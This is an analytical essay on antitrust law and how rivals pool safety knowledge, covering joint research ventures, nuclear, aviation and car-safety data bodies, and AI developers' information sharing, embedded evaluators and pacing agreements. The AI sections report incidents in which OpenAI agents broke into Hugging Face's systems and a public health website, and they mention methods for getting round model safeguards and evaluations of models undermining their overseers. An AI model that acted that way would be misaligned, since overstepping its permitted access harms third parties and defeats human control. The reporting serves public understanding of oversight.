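EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts categories of agreements that are likely to do more good than harm. The current exemption for research agreements, Regulation 2023/1066, took effect on 1 July 2023 and lasts until 30 June 2035.

Competitors qualify for the exemption if their combined share is no more than 25 per cent of the market for products that the research could improve or replace. The exemption lasts as long as the research does. If the partners also use the results together, it continues for seven years after they first sell the resulting product, and then for as long as their combined share stays within the limit. For partners that don't compete, the limit applies only after those seven years.

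An agreement that exceeds the limit can still be legal, but the partners have to assess for themselves whether the benefits outweigh the harm, and to defend that judgement if an authority disagrees.

The exemption applies only if all the partners have full access to the final results for further research and for using them. An agreement loses the exemption if it fixes prices or limits output, with some exceptions for joint production and sales. It is also not exempt if it bars a partner from doing independent research in an unrelated field, or in the same field once the joint work is finished. Partners may, however, promise not to compete with the joint work while it is under way.

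Market share is a poor guide to competition in research, because companies racing to create a new kind of product may have no sales yet. The Commission's draft of the 2023 regulation therefore required at least three competing research efforts besides the joint one. Businesses objected that they could not know what their rivals were working on. The Commission dropped the test but kept the power to withdraw the exemption from particular agreements that harm competition in innovation.

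Economists have questioned the limit. Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Market shares, R&D agreements, and the EU block exemption*, examined the previous version of the regulation, which also used 25 per cent. They found that cooperation can lead firms to do more research precisely when their combined share is high, and argued that theory does not support restricting the exemption to low shares. Spillovers are a similar reason to question the limit, because a venture that includes most of an industry takes into account more of the benefits that would otherwise go to outsiders.

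The risk of price-fixing is the better argument for the limit. Firms with a quarter of a market usually have little to gain from raising their prices together, because their customers can go elsewhere, while firms with 90 per cent have much to gain. To guard against price-fixing, the limit therefore excludes some of the ventures that would do most for research.

### The missing American guidelines

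For most of this century, American companies could also consult guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which the FTC and the Justice Department published in April 2000. The guidelines set out "safety zones" in which the agencies would normally not object. One covered collaborations with no more than 20 per cent of the market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent groups had the means and the incentive to do similar work. Unlike the European draft, this was only guidance, so a company that miscounted its rivals did not automatically lose a legal exemption.

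The agencies withdrew the guidelines on 11 December 2024 and did not replace them. They said the guidelines did not address modern business combinations or fast-changing technologies such as artificial intelligence. The laws on joint research did not change, but companies lost the clearest statement of how the agencies would apply them. A separate 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information remained in force.

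On 23 February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of former antitrust officials about them in *The Prompt* (2026). No replacement appears to have come out by early October.

Several members of the Chamber's panel wanted the safety zones back, mainly because clear limits make it easier to advise clients. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which campaigns for free markets, asked for similar protection for work on cybersecurity and AI safety. It endorsed a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to deny protection to agreements on price, output, wages or customers, and to exchanges of sensitive information unnecessary for the collaboration.

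These requests come mostly from those who would benefit from clearer rules, but their complaint is reasonable. Uncertainty probably discourages cautious companies from harmless research more than it discourages cartels, which already know they are breaking the law. Safety zones based on market share would do less to address agreements to hold back improvements. Such an agreement would fall under Abbott's list only if a court treated slower innovation as a restriction of output or as unrelated to the venture's purpose. The German carmakers' meetings suggest that new guidelines should also cover whether each member remains free to do better than the joint standard.

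### Looking for collusion in the data

The carmakers' cases show that joint research can restrain competition. To find out how often it does, economists have studied the ventures that American companies registered under the 1984 act.

*Collusion Through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) examines the market shares of a venture's members. Members should win customers from outsiders if the research makes them more efficient, and lose customers to outsiders if they collude to raise prices. The table illustrates this with three firms that start with unit costs of 100 and can together sell Q units at a price of 200 − Q. Two of the firms form a venture, and colluding means choosing their output together.

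| What the two members do | Their unit cost | Price | Their market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 125 | 67% |
| Cut costs through research | 90 | 120 | 75% |
| Collude | 100 | 133 | 50% |
| Cut costs and collude | 90 | 130 | 57% |

In the last line, customers pay more and the members' share falls, even though research has lowered the members' costs by 10. If it lowered them by 25, the price and the share would return to their original levels. As long as the outsider's costs stay the same, the price and the members' share move in opposite directions, because the outsider sells more only when the price rises. A fall in the members' share is therefore a sign that customers are worse off.

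Duso and colleagues estimated how market shares changed with membership in research joint ventures, and corrected for companies' choices about whether to join and how much to spend on research. They found signs of collusion where direct competitors belonged to several of the same ventures at once, which created large networks between them. Ventures between companies that did not compete seemed to make their members more efficient.

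Outsiders can also gain market share without any collusion. In the example, if the outsider's costs fell from 100 to 80 and the members did not collude, the members' share would drop to 50 per cent and the price would fall to 120. Established companies that are losing market share to a newcomer may well be the ones that join many ventures. The statistical correction is meant to account for this, but it requires a variable that affects whether companies join and does not otherwise affect their market share.

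A falling share also doesn't show whether members fixed prices or agreed to do less research, since either would help outsiders catch up. The test needs outsiders, so it could have revealed little about the American carmakers in the 1950s, when almost the whole domestic industry belonged to the association.

Goeree and Helland (2010) looked for evidence of collusion in the working paper *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, which Goeree published in revised form in 2022 under the name Sovinsky. They used a change in how the Justice Department treated informers. In August 1993 it promised automatic immunity to the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began, and made immunity available in some cases after one had begun. This made cartels riskier, because any member could now escape punishment by reporting the others, but it did not change what companies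 could learn from joint research. If some companies had been joining ventures in order to collude, fewer should have joined after 1993.

The study covered ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. After allowing for differences between companies and ventures, it estimated that the new policy reduced the probability of joining by 34 per cent in telecommunications, 33 per cent among makers of computers and semiconductors, and 27 per cent in oil refining. These are proportional falls, so a 10 per cent chance of joining would have dropped to between 6.6 and 7.3 per cent.

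Honest companies might also have joined fewer ventures, either because their lawyers worried about how meetings with rivals would look or because a partner could now gain by accusing them of collusion. The size of the fall therefore does not show that a third of ventures were cartels.

Other changes at about the same time could also have affected the number of ventures registered. Congress extended the research act to joint production in June 1993, two months before the new immunity policy. That should have encouraged companies to register more ventures, so it would tend to hide a fall rather than cause one. But Congress also opened up the telecommunications industry in 1996, and the largest oil companies merged with one another at the end of the decade. Either change could have reduced the number of partners available or the need for them. Similar falls in three industries make it less likely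 that events in any one explain the whole result.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem that companies choose their own partners. In *Does R&D Cooperation Facilitate Price Collusion?*, Suetens (2008) had pairs of people act as rival firms, choosing their research and then their prices. Prices were more collusive when the players could make binding agreements on research. This supports the idea that cooperation in one activity spreads to another, but two people in a laboratory can collude more easily than a large industry can, and they face no threat of prosecution.

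Each of these studies has a different innocent explanation. A strong newcomer might explain a shrinking market share, but not why companies stopped joining ventures when confessing to collusion became more attractive. The innocent explanations for those two findings do not apply to the experiment. Together, the studies make it likely that some ventures between direct competitors have helped their members collude, but they do not show how many.

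The evidence on market shares also fits Branstetter and Sakakibara's finding that Japanese consortia tended to produce more patents when their members had similar technologies but different customers. If both findings are right, an authority that was suspicious only of ventures between direct competitors would usually protect customers with little harm to research. The exception would be a problem that only direct competitors can solve, such as cleaning the exhaust of the cars they sell.

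## Pooling knowledge of hazards: nuclear plants, transport and AI developers

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off the emergency cooling water. They found the open valve about twenty minutes later, and the reactor was undamaged because it was running at low power. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake, but no clear warning reached the other plants. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there also cut the cooling water, and about half of the core melted.

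The industry had no routine way of sharing news of a near miss, and no company had much reason to create one. Nobody seems to have kept quiet about the first incident to gain an advantage over a rival.

### Why a hazard is not like a product

Although a company with a better product gains from its rivals' ignorance, a company that has found a hazard often loses if its rivals don't know about it, because regulators and the public may blame the whole industry for one firm's accident. American utilities ordered no new reactors for almost thirty years after the Three Mile Island accident, although orders had already been falling. Under US law, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to about $160 million for each reactor.

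Against this, a firm that reports a hazard admits that it has one. A plaintiff can use the report in court, a regulator can fine the firm for what it describes, and a newspaper can print it. A firm acting in its own interest therefore warns a rival only if

fall in rival's chance of an accident × (own damage from that accident − sales gained from it) > expected cost of disclosure

Suppose a firm could warn a rival about a hazard and lower the rival's chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. The accident would cost the firm 100 through new regulation and lost public confidence, but bring it 40 in sales from customers who leave the rival. The warning is worth 1.2 to the firm, which is 2 per cent of the net loss of 60. If there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody uses the warning in a lawsuit that costs the firm 40, disclosure costs 2 on average, so the firm stays silent. A legal protection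 that cuts the chance of a lawsuit to 1 per cent lowers that cost to 0.4, so the firm gives the warning. But if the accident would bring in more than 100 in sales, the firm would gain from it and would need a reason beyond legal protection to disclose.

The benefit of sharing is also hard to measure, because it consists of accidents that do not happen. An industry that averages one serious accident every ten years has about a 37 per cent chance of going ten years without one, even if its safety does not improve. Safety bodies therefore count near misses, which are far more common, but those counts also rise when staff become more willing to report.

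### Inspection by other nuclear operators

By the end of 1979 the American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. INPO collects reports of incidents and near misses, works out which of them could happen elsewhere, and warns all its members, a service the industry lacked after Davis-Besse.

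About every two years, INPO also sends a team of around twenty people to inspect each plant for two weeks. The team includes engineers on loan from other companies, who take home what they learn. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 but does not publish the rating. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994), a history of the institute, describes how its president showed the ratings to the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting. The head of a badly run plant had to sit among executives whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident at that plant.

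Besides embarrassment, operators with poor ratings face higher insurance premiums, because the insurer they jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, charges less for plants with good ratings. It also requires its customers to belong to INPO. If these pressures fail, the government regulator can act, and at one plant INPO seems to have needed its help. In March 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO's president wrote to the owner's board that the company's management was at fault, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

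Members would probably tell INPO less if outsiders could read what they said. In the 1980s, a campaign group asked the regulator for reports that INPO had voluntarily given it. A federal appeals court let the regulator withhold them in 1992 because INPO did not normally release such documents.

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, and emergency shutdowns became rare. How much INPO contributed is unknown, because the regulator tightened its own rules at the same time and every company belonged to the institute, leaving no outsiders for comparison. Davis and Wolfram (2012) found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that market reforms and mergers caused part of the later improvement, raising reactors' output by about 10 per cent. INPO's inspections also failed to prevent a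 serious lapse at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor.

For its first two decades, INPO had a large advantage over most research joint ventures because its members seldom competed for customers. Most were regional monopolies whose prices the states set, so a customer in Ohio could not switch to a nuclear company in Georgia after an accident. The sales gained, in the condition for disclosure, were therefore close to zero.

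Some states later made power companies compete, which allows a rough test of whether competition harms safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) found no sign that safety had worsened at plants sold to independent companies. This is encouraging, but reactors in the same electricity market compete only weakly with each other. They run nearly all the time because their fuel is cheap, so one could not produce much more if another closed.

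### Flight data with the names removed

Airlines compete for passengers, often on the same route, but many send safety data to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started in 2007. More than forty airlines contribute measurements from flight recorders and confidential reports that pilots and other staff write about their own mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the records, removes details that would identify people, and combines the records with radar and weather data.

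An airline can compare its own record with the industry average but cannot see another airline's. The FAA sees the combined results and has agreed not to use them to punish anyone. FAA rules protect crew who report honest mistakes, but do not cover crimes or deliberate violations. Airlines join voluntarily and usually need consent from pilots' unions to collect much of the data, so the supply of data depends on the promise not to punish.

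Pooling can reveal hazards that a single airline, seeing only a handful of warnings, might put down to bad luck or pilot error. Analysts traced a cluster of ground-proximity warnings around San Francisco Bay to the way controllers were routing aircraft, and the FAA changed the procedures.

ASIAS's overall effect on accidents is unclear. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, an industry and government group, reports that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008, but ASIAS began only at the end of that period. From February 2009 until January 2025, no crash of a US passenger airline killed more than one passenger. By the earlier reasoning about luck, a run this long is good evidence that flying had become very safe, but it is not good evidence that ASIAS was the reason.

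The run ended on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then examined records from roughly the previous three years and found 15,214 occasions near the airport when an airliner and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. These warning signs were already in the data before the collision, but nobody had moved the helicopter route.

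### Crash records that the carmakers do not control

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) applies a similar design to cars. The US road safety agency and a group of carmakers set it up in 2018, again with MITRE as the neutral operator. Each company tells MITRE which safety features it fitted to each vehicle, and the agency supplies police crash reports. MITRE matches the two and publishes results for the industry as a whole, so no company learns how a rival's cars performed.

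MITRE can measure how well automatic braking works by comparing how often cars hit the vehicle in front with how often they are hit from behind. Suppose cars without the feature have 100 crashes of the first kind for every 100 of the second. If cars with it have only 51 for every 100, the feature has prevented about 49 per cent of the crashes it was meant to prevent. The comparison allows for some cars being driven more than others, because a car that spends more time in traffic has more crashes of both kinds.

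PARTS published the 49 per cent figure in 2022, using data from 47 million vehicles made by eight companies. A warning without automatic braking prevented 16 per cent. In a larger study in 2025, the effect of automatic braking rose from 46 per cent in 2015–2017 cars to 52 per cent in 2021–2023 cars.

PARTS has the clearest result of these three bodies, but it measures how well the brakes work, not what the pool added. Cicchino (2017), a researcher at an insurer-funded institute, had already estimated a 50 per cent reduction without such a pool. The pool's advantage is its size, which allows estimates for rarer crashes and for changes over time.

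It also avoids the usual problem of members hiding bad news, because carmakers supply only a routine list of equipment and the police supply the crash records. A company can decline to join, as Tesla did for the first study, but a member cannot omit its own accidents.

| Body | What members share | Who sees it | What enforces it | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Incidents, near misses and access for inspectors | INPO and the plant's owner; other chief executives see ratings | Peer pressure, insurance and a regulator in the background | Much better reliability, with several possible causes |
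| ASIAS | Flight data and staff reports | MITRE; others see only combined results | Contracts and a promise not to punish | Particular hazards corrected; no separate effect on accidents known |
| PARTS | Equipment fitted to each car | MITRE; others see only combined results | Contracts | Automatic braking prevents about half of the relevant crashes |

All three schemes rely on members believing that what they disclose will not be used against them. Only INPO has much power to penalize a member that performs badly.

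### The Frontier Model Forum

The main body through which AI developers pool knowledge of hazards is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

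- vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws, such as ways of getting round a model's safeguards
- threats, meaning people who try to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it
- capabilities of concern, such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act without human direction

The condition for disclosure suggests that companies will share very different amounts of each kind of information. Threats come from outsiders, so a company that reports one admits little about itself. Reporting a flaw is more embarrassing, but the same trick often works on several companies' models, and a warning may save all of them from a scandal. Capabilities of concern are probably the hardest to share, because a company that reports what its unreleased model can do also shows its rivals how far ahead it is.

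The companies are also likely to withhold accidents caused by their own systems during development. The agreement's categories and published examples don't explicitly mention these accidents, which expose a company to the most blame. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general called it one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company deciding whether to tell five competitors about a similar failure would have to expect their records to come up in court.

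The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, warns that sharing quickly loses its value if members fear penalties, liability or a competitive disadvantage. It argues that governments should require reports only of clearly defined incidents and leave near misses to voluntary channels. The Forum's members would benefit from this arrangement, but aviation works in much the same way. The important difference is that the FAA's promise not to punish gives airline staff a protection that AI companies lack.

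Australia may be moving towards mandatory reporting without such protection. After OpenAI agents got into a public health website there, a government review recommended exploring ways to protect those who report incidents and near misses, and the government accepted the recommendations. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the law the government announced the same day does not address limits on how officials may use what companies disclose. There was no draft bill, so the details could still change.

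The agreement's six members in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, including threat detection, model evaluation and safety research. Compliance would be hard to check. For example, members may make training data that correct a known safety gap, and engineers who learn a useful method that way will still know it when they train the next commercial model.

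Companies with weaker models stand to gain the most from the Forum, because they will find fewer dangerous capabilities themselves and need only be members to read the leaders' warnings. When a member contributes little, the Forum cannot easily tell whether it has found little or is withholding what it found.

Outsiders also cannot tell how much information the companies share. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had successfully shared information in the covered categories, from security vulnerabilities to collections of methods for getting round safeguards, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. In the May brief, the Forum called the first year's results promising. Neither document gives the number of reports, the share from each member, or an example of a flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning. Most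 of this could be published as industry totals, as MITRE's results are, without revealing secrets.

A neutral operator with access to members' raw incident records could notice that three companies had each seen the same rare failure once and dismissed it. It could also combine those records with reports from victims of AI incidents, as PARTS combines its members' data with police reports. The Forum has a staff and secure systems, but it has not described any arrangement for analysing all its members' incidents together. It plans to extend sharing to other AI companies and to governments.

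### A common enemy and a common fund

Another exchange through the Forum has an obvious commercial purpose. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were sharing information to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). A developer can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a great many questions and training a cheaper model on the answers, which is called distillation. The three companies' terms forbid this.

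The theory predicts that this exchange will work well. A company that has been targeted has nothing to be ashamed of, and its warning helps rivals stop a competitor that threatens all of them. If only one company blocks the copier, the copier can go to another and may end up with an equally good rival product. The exchange therefore shows that the Forum's channels work, but it's poor evidence that members will use them to admit their own failures.

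The Forum also has a joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research on testing models and reducing their risks. It began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from the founding companies and several philanthropists. As in the SNP Consortium, the funders promised money in advance, which guards against free-riding. The fund's weakness is its small size, since some members of SEMATECH each paid more than $10 million in a single year.

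### Two rivals test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Each relaxed some of its models' usual safeguards so that the other could examine the models themselves. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3.

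The tests found specific, embarrassing weaknesses in both companies' models. On questions designed to provoke false answers, Anthropic's models declined to reply up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. OpenAI found Anthropic's models generally less resistant than its own reasoning models to attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, but judged that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better.

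A rival's engineers can test a company's work well because they know what to look for and don't share the company's reasons for hiding failures. INPO applies the same principle by putting one company's engineers on the team that inspects another's plant.

However, the two companies knew that each would publish on the other. Either might have softened its report in the hope of similar treatment, and readers could not have detected it. A third party that chose the tests and published both sets of results would remove that temptation and make the results easier to compare, since each company had designed its tests with its own models in mind.

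The exercise covered only models that customers could already use. The rivals did not see each other's unreleased models, training methods or internal incidents, the areas where companies have the most to hide. Their trust in each other was also limited. That August Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to its models in a dispute over commercial terms, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

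### An authority that is still a plan

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most powerful AI models before their release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers and is funded by the firms it oversees.

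Accounts differ on whether the resulting Standards Authority for Frontier AI already exists, but the first-hand evidence shows only that it was planned. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, people familiar with the plan told reporters that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December.

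Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create an authority that would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo reports in *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* that they have not decided whether the authority will test models itself or only write the standards.

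An authority that only writes standards will depend on what companies tell it, and can expect them to withhold incidents that show they missed the standard. If it also runs its own tests, it will discover some failures itself, but it will need far more money, which Hassabis expected to come mostly from industry.

Enforcement is the other large gap. FINRA has power because US law requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to it, so a firm it expels loses its business. An AI company that left the planned authority would lose only a certificate. The nuclear industry has enforced its own standards through INPO without such a law, but INPO could rely on an insurer and a regulator, and its members would have had to help pay for one another's accidents. AI developers do not yet face comparable pressure. If the three founders also required unanimous agreement on every standard, the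 least careful of them could set the level for all, just as any American carmaker could hold back a smog device in the 1950s.

The companies that most need inspecting may also decline to join. In November 2026 ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed a declaration in Paris promising some independent testing and early warnings of danger. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign, though Google is helping to plan the authority.

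### Evaluators inside the companies

The authority is still a plan, but outside evaluators have already started work inside two of the companies. Both promised in September 2026 to give independent experts the kind of access their own employees have. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' and the company's understanding of its systems, without publishing information that criminals or competitors could use.

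Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six employees of METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI, have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic may remove narrow kinds of information from METR's reports but cannot veto the findings, and METR can object publicly to any removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

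OpenAI announced four partners on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the people and systems that control them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own safety tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

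Critics say this falls well short of the access OpenAI promised. None of the four can read the company's internal messages, and only two seem free to talk to staff, according to a safety researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

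The restriction on conversations is the most serious, because staff know about the failures that nobody wrote down. Apollo's terms, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, forbid it to publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency". It is useful because readers at least learn that information is missing, but they cannot tell whether it is trivial or alarming.

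Evaluators also have to stay on good terms with the companies they inspect. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their inspectors, and a group that writes a harsh report may not be invited back. INPO's inspectors have less to fear, because a plant can't choose a different institute. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed a White House safety accord in September agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so more evaluators will soon face the same pressure.

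Embedded evaluators inspect AI developers but don't pool what they learn. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle notice that one company had already solved a problem the other was struggling with. But Anthropic withholds the design of its models, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and it has separated the embedded METR team from the rest of METR. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains. An engineer on an INPO team, by contrast, is expected to take good ideas back to another plant.

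The separation is sensible when the inspected companies compete as hard as these do. MITRE's example suggests a way to relax it. The evaluators could send a neutral operator a description of each hazard with the company's name and methods removed, and the operator could warn the other companies. With only a few leading developers, though, removing the name may not hide much, since a warning about a failure in the largest training run ever attempted could have come from only a few companies.

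### When information makes a race more dangerous

Everything so far assumes that rivals are safer when they know more. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model in which the opposite can happen. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to have, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest

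score = capability − safety

If the winner chose a safety of 0.6, the world has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, and neither gains anything if the other wins. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own precautions. With a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. In a tie, it is 100 per cent.

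Suppose instead that neither team knows even its own capability. A team that cuts a little safety gains a slightly better chance of winning but makes victory worth less, and with these numbers the loss is large enough that both choose full safety. Working through the model's rules gives these averages:

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% |
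| Both capabilities | 42% |

Most of the increase comes from teams learning their own strength, which real companies already know. News about the rival adds 9 points on average in this example. It does the most harm in a close race, because the leader then knows that it could lose by being careful.

The usual reply is that safety findings are different from news about capabilities, and the model supports this. Suppose someone discovers how to achieve the same safety with half the loss of speed and tells both teams. A leader that is 0.3 ahead can then reach a safety level of 0.6 without falling behind, which cuts the chance of disaster from 70 to 40 per cent. The finding does not change who is ahead, so the leader has no reason to hide it.

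The two kinds of information can be hard to separate. A company that warns its rivals about a worrying capability also reveals its own progress, and the rivals may speed up their own work in response. The warning may still be worth giving if they were about to release a similar system without checking for that capability. A neutral operator could limit what a warning reveals by telling each company only what to test for, not who found the capability or when.

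The model is also simpler than the real race. It has one winner, one disaster and no regulator, and it treats safety as a number each company chooses. Its fairly narrow lesson for the sharing bodies is that they should pass on information about methods and flaws freely and be more careful with anything that shows who is ahead.

### Trials that endanger outsiders

The argument that pooling cures free-riding is based only on the benefits and costs to the firms. In the earlier bandit example, a pool of four rivals would pay 0.5 for a further trial worth 1 to the group, although no firm would do so alone. If the trial also does an average of 0.8 of harm to people outside the group, its total cost is 1.3, which exceeds its benefit of 1, so the pool should not run it. Without the pool, free-riding would prevent the trial and incidentally protect the public.

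An AI developer's experiment can itself be a hazard to other companies. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which was not a partner in OpenAI's research. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests on a finished model just before its release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An agreement to give companies the information they need before a dangerous experiment is therefore more useful than one to share the results afterwards.

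Pooling can lower or raise the risk to outsiders. It lowers the risk when one company's result lets three others cancel the same dangerous test, and raises it when companies split the cost of a test that none would have run alone. Nuclear operators can learn from Three Mile Island without another meltdown, and INPO's main work is to spread lessons from past incidents. AI developers could also share their past failures at no additional risk to anyone, but they have more reason to withhold records of these failures than any other records.

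## Agreements among AI developers: sharing, standards and pace

When an AI developer warns its rivals about a failure, all of them remain free to build and sell what they like. They are less free if they agree on a test that every model must pass before release, and less free still if they agree to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, which is called a pacing agreement. In the autumn of 2026, American executives, officials and lawyers argued about whether developers need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. They often did not say which kind of cooperation they meant, so some of them disagreed less than it appears.

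### What each agreement could restrain

| Agreement | Competition it could restrain | Likely treatment by American courts |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging safety findings | Little, unless the findings reveal capabilities, spending or release dates | Rule of reason, usually with little risk |
| Common tests for release | Small developers may be unable to afford the tests, and members may delay products together | Rule of reason, with more risk if the test shuts out a rival |
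| Slowing development | The race to offer a better model sooner | Possibly illegal whatever its purpose |

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) suggests that AI developers could test one another's models, report incidents and near misses, or trade methods for keeping models under control. The nearest legal precedent is a 2014 statement in which the FTC and the Justice Department said that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A Mondaq article notes that the statement dealt with technical details, such as signs of an attack and defences, and not with prices, output or strategic plans.

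A warning about a new way to bypass a model's safeguards is technical in the same sense, but one about an unreleased model's capabilities is harder to classify because it shows rivals how far the developer has got. A leader that learns its rivals are a year behind has less reason to hurry, so customers may wait longer for a better model even though no developer has promised to slow down.

Common tests save customers from having to compare each developer's own claims, but companies can also use them to keep rivals out. In 1980 American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited about 230 people to vote against approving plastic pipe at a fire-safety association, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused the steel makers immunity from an antitrust suit. A test's cost alone can have a similar effect. A $20 million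 test would take 0.1 per cent of a year's revenue from a developer that earns $20 billion and 40 per cent from one that earns $50 million.

A pacing agreement restrains competition more directly. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat it as an agreement to restrict output, and a safety motive may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

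Developers could reply that a limit on pace was a necessary part of a genuine research venture, and a court would then weigh the benefits against the harm. Holland & Knight thinks developers would face much less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable. No American court appears to have ruled on either kind of agreement among AI developers.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

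On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier." He argued that developers were using AI to build better AI faster than safety research could keep up, and pointed to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer would let independent evaluators work inside the company, much as government supervisors work inside large banks.
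- Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to development.
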